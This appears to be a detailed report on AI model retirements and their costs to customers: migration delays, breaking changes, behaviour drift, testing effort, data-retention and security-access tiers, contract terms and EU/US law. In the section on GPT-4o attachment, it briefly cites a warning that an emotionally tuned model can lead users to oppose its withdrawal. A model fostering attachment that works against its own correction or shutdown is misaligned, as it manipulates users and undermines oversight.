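Many customers miss the published shutdown date. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched GitHub for code changes that moved a project off a retired model, and matched 5,139 of them to retirements at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An estimated 82% of the switches came after the model's shutdown date, and the median switch came 39 days after it.

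Not all of those projects had broken. Two people read a sample of the late switches and classed 40% as repairs to a live product and 45% as planned changes with no mention of a failure. Some projects may have had no users at the time. A company with paying customers would probably notice sooner, though popular projects in the data switched just as late as obscure ones.

Kim argues that longer notice makes customers act earlier. Only 14% of switches from OpenAI's Assistants API, which had a year's notice, were late. But customers had to rewrite their code to switch, which may have made them plan ahead. For four OpenAI retirements with about six months' notice, between 59% and 97% of switches were late, not much better than the 79% to 98% for Anthropic's shorter notices.

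### How a retirement breaks a product

In the simplest case, whatever feature depended on the model stops working. Anthropic says a request to a retired Claude model returns a "not found" error. But in 14 of the 180 genuine switches that Kim's readers checked, the program had hidden the failure and shown the user something else; one breed-identification app answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

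A customer may have to change more than the model's name in its code, because new models can reject old settings. The best-known setting is temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. Programmers often set it to zero to get steadier answers. Anthropic's models from the 4.7 generation onwards return an error if a request sets temperature, or either of two related settings, to anything but the default. A company that moves from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5.5 and leaves its temperature at zero will get errors until it deletes the setting. Anthropic suggests guiding the model through the prompt instead.

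A customer can also get this error without changing models, just by updating Anthropic's client library, the ready-made code that programmers install to reach the API. On 21 October 2026 Anthropic released an API version that removes the three settings for every model. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, its new client libraries use that version by default.

Anthropic's *Migration guide* calls Opus 5 a "drop-in upgrade" for Opus 4.8 at the same price, but lists two changes that break existing code and two missing features, including the tool for fetching web pages. In the forum thread *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, a developer who had studied that move warned of three breaking changes. Opus 4.7 also divided text into tokens differently, so the same input could produce up to 1.35 times as many tokens and, at an unchanged price per token, cost up to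 35% more.

When a product uses an alias, a model name that the provider can point to a newer version, its behaviour can change without any error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same alias, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that when the company removed GPT-4o from the ChatGPT app, it automatically moved existing conversations and custom GPTs (assistants that users set up with their own instructions) to newer models. An assistant that a whole department relied on could therefore end up running on a model that nobody there had tried it with.

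Customers with fine-tuned models lose the most work, because their version shuts down with its base model and OpenAI is closing the service they would need to retrain on a newer one. A company with a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini will have to reproduce its behaviour by giving a general model instructions and examples, or train another supplier's model. In Kim's data, projects with fine-tuned models added a median of 693 lines of code when they switched, compared with 6 for projects that only send prompts. The first figure is rough because it comes from only 62 projects.

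### Does the new model behave the same way?

The question first drew wide attention when Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 in *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* They reported that the June snapshot was much worse at recognizing prime numbers and at writing code that ran without edits. Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 was deteriorating.

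The essay *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* showed that this was a misreading. All 500 numbers in the test were prime. When the critics added 500 non-prime numbers, the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "not prime", so both were equally bad at the task. The newer version's code had failed because of extra text around it, and nobody had checked whether the code itself was correct. The critics concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed, but that there was no evidence that it had become less capable. They added that a change in behaviour is enough to break a product.

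Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, measured recent changes far more carefully. They asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the same 900 questions, 50 times each, changing only the model name. They counted performance on a question as reliably better or worse only if the share of correct answers moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant. As a check, they shuffled the results between models 1,000 times and found almost no false alarms.

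| Change of model | Test | Average score (points) | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Olympiad mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
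| | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

In every row, results improved on some questions and worsened on others, so an upgrade that raises the average can still hurt a customer whose product depends on one narrow task. The drop in instruction following came almost entirely from formatting. Under looser scoring that allowed small differences in layout, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 0.04 points below GPT-5.5. Such differences wouldn't matter to a person reading the answer, but a program that expects an exact layout may fail. Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models sometimes fail, so changes are probably rarer in easy, routine work.

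The smaller case studies also report formatting problems. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes Tursio, a search product that turns questions into database queries. Its prompts passed every test on GPT-4-32k, 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5 Preview. GPT-4.5 Preview sometimes printed messages that the software couldn't read, and both newer models misread a column called "TIMES_LATE" as a time. The company got GPT-4.1 back to 100% by rewriting its prompts, but it had rewritten them to pass those same tests. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a small manual study of Claude models, found that Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript where the task called for Python, and that Opus 4.5 wrapped its answers in extra data.

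### Are replacements better and cheaper?

Developers reply that customers usually end up with a better model, often for less money. The most detailed published account of a migration supports them. In *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), Casey, Roberts and colleagues at Verint, which sells customer-service software, describe having to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a service that answers 5.3 million questions a month for call-centre staff. They compared eleven candidates with the old model.

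They first dropped the models that could not keep to the required output format, including two from OpenAI. They then graded the remaining models' answers automatically. Because automatic graders make mistakes, people checked 146 answers by hand, and the team used the grader's error rates to estimate how confident it could be in each difference between models. The team rejected any model that was slow or that it could not confidently call an improvement.

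Verint chose Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, for most of the work. On Verint's test set, it answered correctly an estimated 9.8 percentage points more often than Claude 3 Haiku (90% interval 4.2 to 16.2), and it was faster and cheaper. The old prompt needed few changes beyond the addition of some formatting examples.

This is evidence that newer models are better, but weaker evidence that customers gain from retirement, because Verint could have moved to Qwen at any time and Anthropic's decision only set the deadline. Anthropic's recommended successor, Claude Haiku 4.5, had the highest estimated accuracy of the candidates, but it was in a higher price tier and wasn't available in three of the four non-US regions the team listed.

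A replacement model may cost less or more than the old one. GPT-5.1 cost half as much as GPT-4o for input and the same for output, VentureBeat reported in 2025. But in the OpenAI forum thread *Clarification needed*, a customer who used GPT-5 mini to sort large volumes of text found that the recommended replacement, GPT-5.4 mini, cost more. OpenAI has since recommended a different model, GPT-6.1 Terra. The customer's bill also depends on the length of the answers. In Xu and Wu's tests, GPT-5.5 used about half as many tokens as GPT-5.4 on mathematics, while GPT-5.6 Sol used 36% more than GPT-5.5 on instruction-following tasks.

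### A migration in numbers

Even a customer who expects the new model to be better has to check that it is. The numbers in the following example are invented, except for the 60 days' notice, which is Anthropic's minimum.

Suppose an insurer uses a model to sort 50,000 letters a month. The old model sorts 92% correctly. The new one would sort 90% correctly, which means 1,000 more mistakes a month, but the insurer doesn't know this. It has a test set of 300 letters with known answers and wants to know whether that is enough to reveal such a drop.

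Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends giving both models the same questions and analysing the difference on each one, because this removes much of the noise that comes from some questions being harder than others. Say that 5% of letters go from right to wrong and 3% from wrong to right. The variance of the difference is then 0.05 + 0.03 − 0.02², or 0.0796. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 95% confidence level, the company needs the drop to be 2.8 times its standard error, so the number of letters is:

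(2.8 ÷ 0.02)² × 0.0796 ≈ 1,560

If the company gave each model a separate set of letters, it would need about 3,200 per model. With its existing 300, a measured drop of two points would have a 95% interval from a drop of 5.2 points to a gain of 1.2, and the company would have only about a one in four chance of detecting a real drop of that size. Free software, such as the library described in *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), can do these calculations, but somebody still has to find and label another 1,260 letters.

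| Step | Working days |
|---|---|
| Find every program that uses the old model | 4 |
| Remove settings the new model rejects | 3 |
| Label 1,260 more letters, with two people doing 45 a day each | 14 |
| Run both models and examine the 125 letters on which only one is right | 3 |
| Adjust the prompt and test again | 10 |
| Move the letters over gradually | 5 |
| **Total** | **39** |

Sixty days contain about 43 working days, so the insurer finishes with four to spare if it starts on the day of the announcement and nothing goes wrong. With only one person labelling, it would overrun by about ten working days. The results will also be less precise than the plan assumes if many of the letters come from the same few senders, because those letters count as fewer independent cases. On one reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times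 the one calculated as if the questions were independent. The insurer should also keep some letters back for the second test, since a prompt adjusted to fix mistakes on particular letters will do better on those letters than on new ones.

### Firms that must validate a model again

A bank or a maker of medical software may have to do all this and then get a reviewer's approval. Banks commonly have a separate team examine a model before using it for decisions such as lending. In the United States, a maker of medical devices can ask the Food and Drug Administration to authorize a plan for specified future changes, so that each one doesn't need a new review. But it is hard to specify a replacement model that its developer hasn't released yet.

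*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a fixed set of tests, based on important cases and past failures, that a firm would rerun whenever it changes the model, the prompt or the documents the model draws on. The firm would check for new factual errors, weaker refusals, leaks of sensitive data and signs of bias, but wouldn't require the new answers to match the old ones word for word. It would keep the results as a record of why it accepted the change or went back to the previous version.

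Once a model is retired, the customer can't go back to it. A firm that finds a serious fault in the replacement on day 55 has to either release a product it doesn't trust or switch the feature off. If the insurer in the example also needed an independent review of 30 working days, the change would take 69 days in all, which is longer than Anthropic's minimum notice but well within the six months that OpenAI normally promises. The burden depends on the use, though. A bank that uses a model to tidy up meeting notes has little reason to do a full validation.

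### Researchers who can't repeat their results

A scientist who has published a finding about a model, or used one as a measuring instrument, can't repeat the experiment once the model is gone. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) used GPT-4o mini to classify tens of thousands of posts from people protesting the loss of GPT-4o. Once OpenAI shuts down GPT-4o mini in January, nobody will be able to repeat the classification with it.

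Results can become impossible to repeat even before a model is retired. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment that used a dated snapshot of GPT-4o to judge the work of other AI systems. All eight runs in May 2026 showed a clear effect. In June the researchers repeated the experiment with the same snapshot, and all eight runs came out at exactly zero. They concluded that OpenAI must have changed the model without announcing it. That is possible, but they had no way to inspect the model, and eight results of exactly zero could also mean that part of their own software had stopped working.

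Archiving a model's answers helps with part of the problem. Xu and Wu published all 135,000 answers they collected, with dates and settings, so others can check the scoring or apply a different standard. But researchers can't use an archive to test something new, such as how GPT-5.4 would have responded to a different wording. Those who only need a model as a measuring instrument can avoid the problem by using an open-weight one, but that doesn't work for those who study how commercial models affect their users.

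### People attached to a particular model

Some people lose something that test sets don't measure. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and the company soon brought it back. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI promised substantial notice of any future removal after the protest. But it gave only about two weeks' notice before the final withdrawal in February 2026.

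Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts from nine days of the first protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. One person wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another had used the model as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden removal a huge blow. Demands for rights or a say appeared in 52% of posts that described the change as forced on users, compared with 15% of the rest. This suggests that the manner of the removal added to the anger, though only 31 posts described it that way.

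Wu's larger collection covers 61,846 posts in 38 languages and runs until March 2026. Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, and 28% said that no other model was an adequate substitute. Both studies cover only people who chose to protest, with 381 accounts in Lai's and 6,270 in Wu's. Many of these people posted repeatedly, so neither study can show how common this attachment was among ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users.

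Four days after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it also ended "chatgpt-4o-latest", the alias that was the only API name to follow the versions used in ChatGPT. After that, people could not get the GPT-4o they had been talking to anywhere. GPT-4o remained available on the API as dated snapshots, but these stop at November 2024, and ChatGPT had used later versions.

It is harder to say whether users should have been able to keep GPT-4o. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) notes that users had described the model as a substitute for a therapist. It also cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal, which makes their attachment a safety concern. If that is right, keeping GPT-4o indefinitely might have harmed some of the people who asked for it. That risk would still not justify such short notice, since people who rely heavily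 on a model for support probably need more time to adjust than others.

### What customers can do, and what each defence misses

A customer that pins a dated snapshot isn't switched to another model when an alias is updated, but this protection lasts only until the snapshot retires. The snapshot's behaviour may also change before then. In *Test Before You Deploy*, a piece of database code from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The researchers suspected a hidden change in Anthropic's systems, though ordinary randomness could explain a single failure.

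**Standing tests.** Having a test set ready before the announcement would save the insurer 14 of its 39 days, which probably makes it the most useful measure on this list. Few projects seem to have one. Only 4.5% of the code changes that Kim collected mentioned an evaluation suite. Tests miss problems that nobody thought to test for, and asking each question only once misses many of the others, because answers vary between runs. Customers are also safer keeping their tests on their own systems. OpenAI scheduled the shutdown of its Evals service for 30 November 2026 and directed customers to another product, so customers who had built their tests there had to migrate those too.

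Some companies send requests through a gateway, a service or layer of code that can pass them to models from different developers. This should make it easier to switch to a second supplier, but in Kim's data, projects that already had such a layer were about as late as the others (70% against 72%). They also added more lines of code, perhaps because they were bigger projects. A gateway can also hide problems. OpenRouter, a commercial gateway, ignores the temperature setting when it passes a request to Claude Sonnet 5, so the customer gets an answer with no sign that the setting had no effect. A second supplier is a workable alternative only if the customer has already tuned and tested its prompts on that supplier's model. That takes as much work as a second migration, and the second model also has a retirement date.

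A customer with its own copy of an open-weight model decides when to stop using it. If a hosting company drops the model, the customer can run the same weights elsewhere. But it has to pay for hardware or hosting, run its own safeguards and fix its own security problems, and the model's knowledge goes out of date. There may also be fewer usable models than there seem to be, since Verint's internal checks had ruled out many over bias, licensing or where the data would be processed. For the insurer, a hosted model and a good test set are probably less trouble. A firm that may have to rerun an old decision for a regulator has a much stronger reason to keep its own copy of the weights.

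## What happens when the permitted model is retired and its replacement is in another tier?

A customer can test a replacement model, find it better than the old one, and still be unable to use it because it comes with different terms. So far, Anthropic has not put its customers in this position. For every retirement it lists, it recommends an Opus, Sonnet or Haiku model as the replacement, and none of those is a Covered Model. But it has not promised to continue doing this, and some of OpenAI's security customers are already closer to being in that position.

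### How long zero data retention could last

Anthropic tells customers with zero data retention (ZDR) that they can "continue to use prior Claude models" under their existing agreements. It sets no end date for this permission, but the permission is worth nothing once the models have gone. These are the earliest dates on which Anthropic might retire its active models outside the Covered category:

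| Model | Earliest retirement | Days from 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2027 | 62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17 February 2027 | 74 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2027 | 132 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2027 | 174 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30 June 2027 | 207 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2027 | 231 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2027 | 291 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September 2027 | 297 |
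| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 7 October 2027 | 306 |

The table leaves out Haiku 4.5, which passed its earliest date in October and which Anthropic could now retire on 60 days' notice.

Suppose that Anthropic designates every model it releases from now on and withdraws the temporary permission to use Fable models with ZDR. Suppose also that a customer can't use Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, under which customers store the monitored text themselves, perhaps because it buys Claude through Microsoft, where that option is not yet available, or because it has promised its clients that nobody will keep a copy. This customer could count on ZDR for 306 days, until 7 October 2027, but for the last nine days its only choice would be Haiku 5.5, the cheapest model in the range. A customer that needs an Opus model could count on 291 days. If Anthropic gave only its minimum notice, that customer might not learn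 until 24 July that Opus 5.5 was being retired.

Anthropic marks each of these dates "not sooner than" and calls them all tentative. Its recent models have mostly lasted 12 to 14 months, so Haiku 5.5 would more likely retire between October and December 2027.

The premise hasn't come true either. Since the first designations on 9 June 2026, Anthropic has released five models outside the category, and each has made the end date later. On 9 June the newest undesignated model was Opus 4.8, so the same calculation would have given an end date of 28 May 2027.

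Anthropic sets each model's earliest retirement date a year after release, so a customer can count on ZDR only until one year after the latest undesignated model came out. Even if Anthropic keeps releasing such models, the customer never has more than a year of assured access. A company that promises a client three years of ZDR on Claude is therefore relying on at least three further releases that Anthropic has not committed to.

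The temporary permission adds little time. Unless Anthropic extends it to newer models, it will lapse when Fable 5.2 is retired. Anthropic could retire Fable 5.2 from 9 November 2027, which is 33 days after the earliest retirement date for Haiku 5.5.

Anthropic seems unlikely to designate its cheapest models. More plausibly, it would designate the next Opus and leave the Sonnet and Haiku lines alone. If it did, a customer that needed ZDR would have to move down to a Sonnet model once Opus 5.5 was retired. An insurer that uses Claude to sort letters would hardly notice. A law firm whose agent works through a large case file for hours would probably lose more, because Anthropic considers Opus 5.5 clearly better than Sonnet 5.5 at long, open-ended tasks.

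### A tier that covers only some models

OpenAI's approval for a Daybreak tier reduces refusals only on the models that OpenAI has added to that tier. Daybreak Blue, the tier for routine defensive work, is the only one that individuals can apply for. At the end of November 2026, OpenAI listed these safeguards:

| Model | With Daybreak Blue | With Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol and earlier supported models | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
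| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards, unless the organization also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | Existing customers only |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

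GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol came out a week apart in September, at the same basic price, according to OpenAI. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but it doesn't do so for individuals on GPT-6.1 Sol. An independent malware analyst therefore has to choose between the older model and a newer one that refuses more of her work.

The analyst would lose the older model when OpenAI retired it. As of 18 November, OpenAI had not announced a shutdown date for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna. If they last as long as GPT-5, which will have run for 491 days, GPT-5.6 Sol will shut down in November 2027 and the two GPT-6 models in January 2028. The analyst would still have her approval after that, but it would no longer reduce refusals on any model unless OpenAI had extended Blue to newer ones.

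Customers who use Blue through Amazon Bedrock may reach that point first, because the only Blue model OpenAI lists there is a version of GPT-5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's own API, customers can use an alias. OpenAI's *Daybreak Blue* says it points to the company's flagship general-purpose models, and at the end of August it pointed to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has since released Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and Blue alone doesn't reduce refusals on either.

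OpenAI has extended Blue once. On 21 November, it said it was working to reduce refusals on Astra for Blue customers. By 30 November, it had done so for Blue users whose organization also has Red approval, and had included GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra. The extension did not cover individuals or the GPT-6.2 models.

There may be a good safety reason for this. OpenAI checks individuals less thoroughly than organizations with Red access, and a stronger model is more useful to an attacker who gets past the check. It would be reasonable to keep Blue at a fixed level of ability, but as OpenAI retired the models at that level, the tier would gradually run out of models. OpenAI hasn't said whether it intends Blue to keep up with its general models.

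The loss would mainly affect routine defensive work. In OpenAI's August test, Blue made almost no difference to advanced requests, so a customer who mostly makes advanced requests would lose little.

### The retirement of GPT-5.5-Cyber

On 5 November 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5-Cyber, an older model specialized for security work, would leave the API on 1 February 2027. It released GPT-6 Cyber the same day. In its retirement schedule, where it normally names a replacement, OpenAI wrote "The most capable cyber model available to you." Which model that is depends on what OpenAI has approved:

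- An organization with Daybreak Red, which requires single sign-on according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, can move to GPT-5.6 Cyber.
- An organization that also has separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber can move to that model.
- A customer without Red can't use either. The nearest substitute is a general model such as GPT-6 Sol, with Blue if the customer has it.

Most affected customers should end up better off. In OpenAI's tests on advanced security requests, reported in August, GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3% and GPT-5.6 Cyber completed 95.0%. There may also be very few affected customers without Red access, because OpenAI lists GPT-5.5-Cyber as a Red model.

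A security team with ZDR that wants GPT-6 Cyber will generally also have to set up Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's system for monitoring text that the customer stores. So the retirement of one model could lead the team to apply for a new approval and change how it handles its data. It could avoid both by choosing GPT-5.6 Cyber, but only until OpenAI retires that model.

OpenAI gave 88 days' notice, although the model counts as a preview, which it may retire after as little as two weeks.

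### What the contracts promise

Neither developer's standard contract guarantees customers access to a particular model. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* lets customers use "the Services", which Anthropic provides "as available". Anthropic can end the contract without giving a reason on 30 days' notice, although it promises 60 days' notice before retiring a model.

The 60-day promise may not be part of the contract. Anthropic makes it on a documentation page, while the contract limits the parties' agreement to its own text and the documents it incorporates. The retirement page is not among the documents it lists, so a customer who got only 30 days' notice could have trouble enforcing the promise. Even if the customer proved a breach, the contract rules out recovering the cost of a substitute and caps any recovery at the past year's fees.

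Anthropic may also suspend any part of its service if providing it would become materially more expensive, and it accepts no liability for the customer's losses. This clause lets it withdraw an expensive old model from a customer without formally retiring it, though there is no sign that it has done so.

Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, the customer agrees that Anthropic may keep and review data from Covered Models, and that this "supersedes any modified retention commitments", with zero data retention (ZDR) as the example. These terms also prevail over the main contract. Anthropic can therefore override a company's account-wide ZDR agreement for any model by adding that model to the list of Covered Models. Anthropic normally has to wait 30 days before a change to its contract takes effect, but adding a model to the list doesn't change the contract.

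The same document lets Anthropic change or end a trusted access program, or one customer's access to it. How much notice the customer gets, if any, depends on the program's own terms.

OpenAI's agreement gives customers a little more. In the May 2025 version, OpenAI promises to notify customers if an update materially reduces what its services can do. Customers then have five business days to decide whether to leave, and those who leave must give 30 days' notice. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* quotes the same deadline from a version dated January 2026.

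Five business days is very little time. The insurer in the earlier example needed 39 working days to find out whether a new model was good enough. OpenAI could also argue that retiring a model doesn't reduce its services if a stronger one takes its place. A Blue customer could answer this better than most, because the stronger model would refuse work that the old one accepted. But the right to leave doesn't cover beta features. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) count previews as beta features, so the right probably doesn't cover GPT-5.5-Cyber.

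Leaving may also be expensive. Under the 2025 agreement, the unpaid part of a minimum commitment becomes due immediately if the agreement ends, unless the customer ended it "for cause". The agreement doesn't say whether leaving over reduced services counts as cause. If it doesn't count, a company that had committed to spend $1 million with OpenAI over a year, and had spent $400,000 when the model it used was retired, could owe the remaining $600,000 for a service it can no longer use.

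Customers might also be able to rely on OpenAI's guarantee that its services will match its documentation in all material respects. If its published notice periods count as documentation, a customer who got 92 days' notice for GPT-4.1 instead of six months could claim a breach. Anthropic's terms contain no such guarantee.

The US government has obtained better terms from OpenAI. On 30 April 2026 the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, approved a version of the agreement in which OpenAI promises to refund unused fees if it discontinues services the customer has contracted for. This version omits the clause that makes the rest of a commitment due at once, and it requires OpenAI to keep providing the service during a dispute. OpenAI still doesn't promise access to any particular model, so it could retire one without discontinuing the service. But the agreement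 shows that OpenAI will change these clauses for a large enough customer.

Buying through a cloud partner doesn't solve the problem. Amazon's terms, as ConductAtlas quotes them, allow it to "change, discontinue, or deprecate any of the Services". Amazon promises to notify customers of material changes, but the sentence containing that promise doesn't set a minimum notice period. Anthropic disclaims responsibility for changes that cloud platforms make, and its rules for Covered Models apply on every platform.

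### What switching and exit laws reach

The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, makes it easier for customers to leave a cloud provider. Its definition of a data processing service is broad and probably includes access to a model through an API. A provider can't require more than two months' notice from a customer who wants to switch. It must then help with the move, normally within 30 days, and hand over the customer's data. From 12 January 2027 it may not charge for switching.

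These rights help customers leave a provider, but a customer whose permitted model is retiring may want to stay. The Act doesn't oblige a developer to keep a model running or to offer its successor on the same terms. A customer who leaves can take its prompts and answers but not the model's weights, because the Act protects the provider's trade secrets. The Act also allows early termination penalties, so a spending commitment could still make leaving costly.

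A European customer who began switching before the retirement date could argue that the Act requires the developer to keep the old model available until the move is complete. During a switch, the provider must continue the service under the contract, and the customer may extend the switching period once. The argument would be much easier to make if the contract promised that model, but the standard contracts don't.

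The Act also frees businesses from grossly unfair data-use terms imposed by another business. A business could challenge Anthropic's retention clause under that rule, but it would be hard to show that a 30-day log kept to detect attacks is grossly unfair.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) comes closer to what a customer needs, but it covers only banks, insurers and other financial firms. Since January 2025, a firm that relies on an outside technology service for a critical or important function has needed a documented and tested exit plan that identifies alternatives. Its contract must also provide for an adequate transition period during which the supplier continues the service.

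This gives a bank in Frankfurt a strong argument in negotiations, since it can tell a developer that it can't legally sign without a transition period. But the rule applies when a service ends. If the contract describes the service as access to Claude, Anthropic is still providing it after retiring Opus 5.5. The bank would need to include the model, or the data terms it depends on, in the description of the service. The strictest requirements don't apply if the bank uses the model only to tidy up meeting notes.

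European regulators also supervise some technology suppliers directly under DORA. Their first list of these suppliers, in November 2025, included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The supervision covers whether a supplier manages its risks well enough to keep financial firms running, but not which customers may use which model.

American banks have guidance on the same subject. In June 2023 the Federal Reserve and two other federal regulators jointly recommended that banks negotiate termination rights with reasonable notice from their suppliers, and plan how to move an activity to another supplier or bring it in-house. Guidance on model risk from 2011 advised banks to have a contingency plan in case a supplier's model became unavailable. A bank that followed this advice would have a fallback ready, but it might be a weaker model, and the guidance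 puts no duty on the developer.

The 2023 guidance also recognized that a bank may have little bargaining power and suggested that banks could sometimes do better by negotiating as a group. Large banks did something similar when they helped Anthropic design Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. They could also ask for contract terms as a group.

### Clauses that would close the gap

A customer with some bargaining power could ask for clauses like the following. A lawyer would have to tighten the wording, and the customer should also get a sentence saying that these clauses prevail over the developer's service terms. Otherwise, the clause on Covered Models in those terms could override what the customer negotiated.

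> *Criteria.* The developer will publish the abilities that lead it to place a model under special terms. Whenever it releases a model, it will tell the customer in writing which terms apply and why.

A developer might refuse this because dangers change faster than contracts, and because detailed criteria could tell attackers what the developer watches for. It might also fear that customers would use the criteria to challenge safety decisions in arbitration. The clause could address that last concern by entitling the customer to reasons but not to a different decision.

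> *Notice of designation.* The developer will give 60 days' notice before it applies special terms to a model the customer already uses. It may act sooner if the law requires or if it has evidence of a serious new danger, and it will say which reason applies.

This clause covers only models already in use, because advance notice for new ones would mean telling customers about unreleased products or delaying launches. Anthropic has so far designated models only around their release, so the clause wouldn't have affected any of its decisions. Anthropic would probably object mainly to the exception. If it discovered that a model already on sale was much better at hacking than its tests had shown, it wouldn't want to argue about whether the evidence was serious enough. A customer could reasonably accept a loose exception, since even a brief explanation would be more than Anthropic promises now.

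> *Overlap.* The developer will not retire a model that the customer uses until it has offered a suitable replacement for at least six months. The customer must be able to use the replacement under the same data terms and with its existing approval.

This is the most valuable of the four because it connects the power to retire a model with the power to designate its successor. Anthropic could still retire Opus 5.5 and designate its successor, but it would have to leave the customer another suitable model. OpenAI would have to extend Blue to another model before retiring the last one on which Blue reduces refusals.

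Judging by its record, Anthropic could have kept this promise for every Opus and Sonnet model it retired in 2026. When Sonnet 4.5 was retired, for example, its customers had already been able to use Sonnet 4.6 with ZDR for nine months. The promise would be harder to keep in future if every better model were dangerous enough to need special terms, because the developer might have to keep an old model running for years on servers it wanted for something else. The developer and the customer might also disagree about what "suitable" means.

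A time limit would make the clause easier for developers to accept. The developer could, for instance, agree to keep the old model available for no more than 12 months after announcing its retirement. The customer would pay for dedicated computing capacity, which OpenAI sometimes sells after shutting down a model. The developer would still want the right to withdraw the old model if its safeguards stopped working.

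> *Exit.* If the customer's model is retired or its terms change, and no suitable replacement is available on the old terms, the customer may leave within 90 days. The developer will refund prepaid fees and cancel the rest of any spending commitment.

Developers use spending commitments to plan how much computing capacity to buy, and a customer could use this clause to escape a bad deal when a rival cuts its prices. Limiting the cancellation to the share spent on the affected model would reduce that risk. OpenAI has already accepted the refund for the US government, so this is probably the easiest clause to get.

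It matters less to a customer with no commitment, which can already leave at any time under Anthropic's standard terms. That customer's problem is finding another model it is allowed to use, and a refund won't help with that. A ZDR customer that can negotiate only one of these clauses should ask for the overlap.
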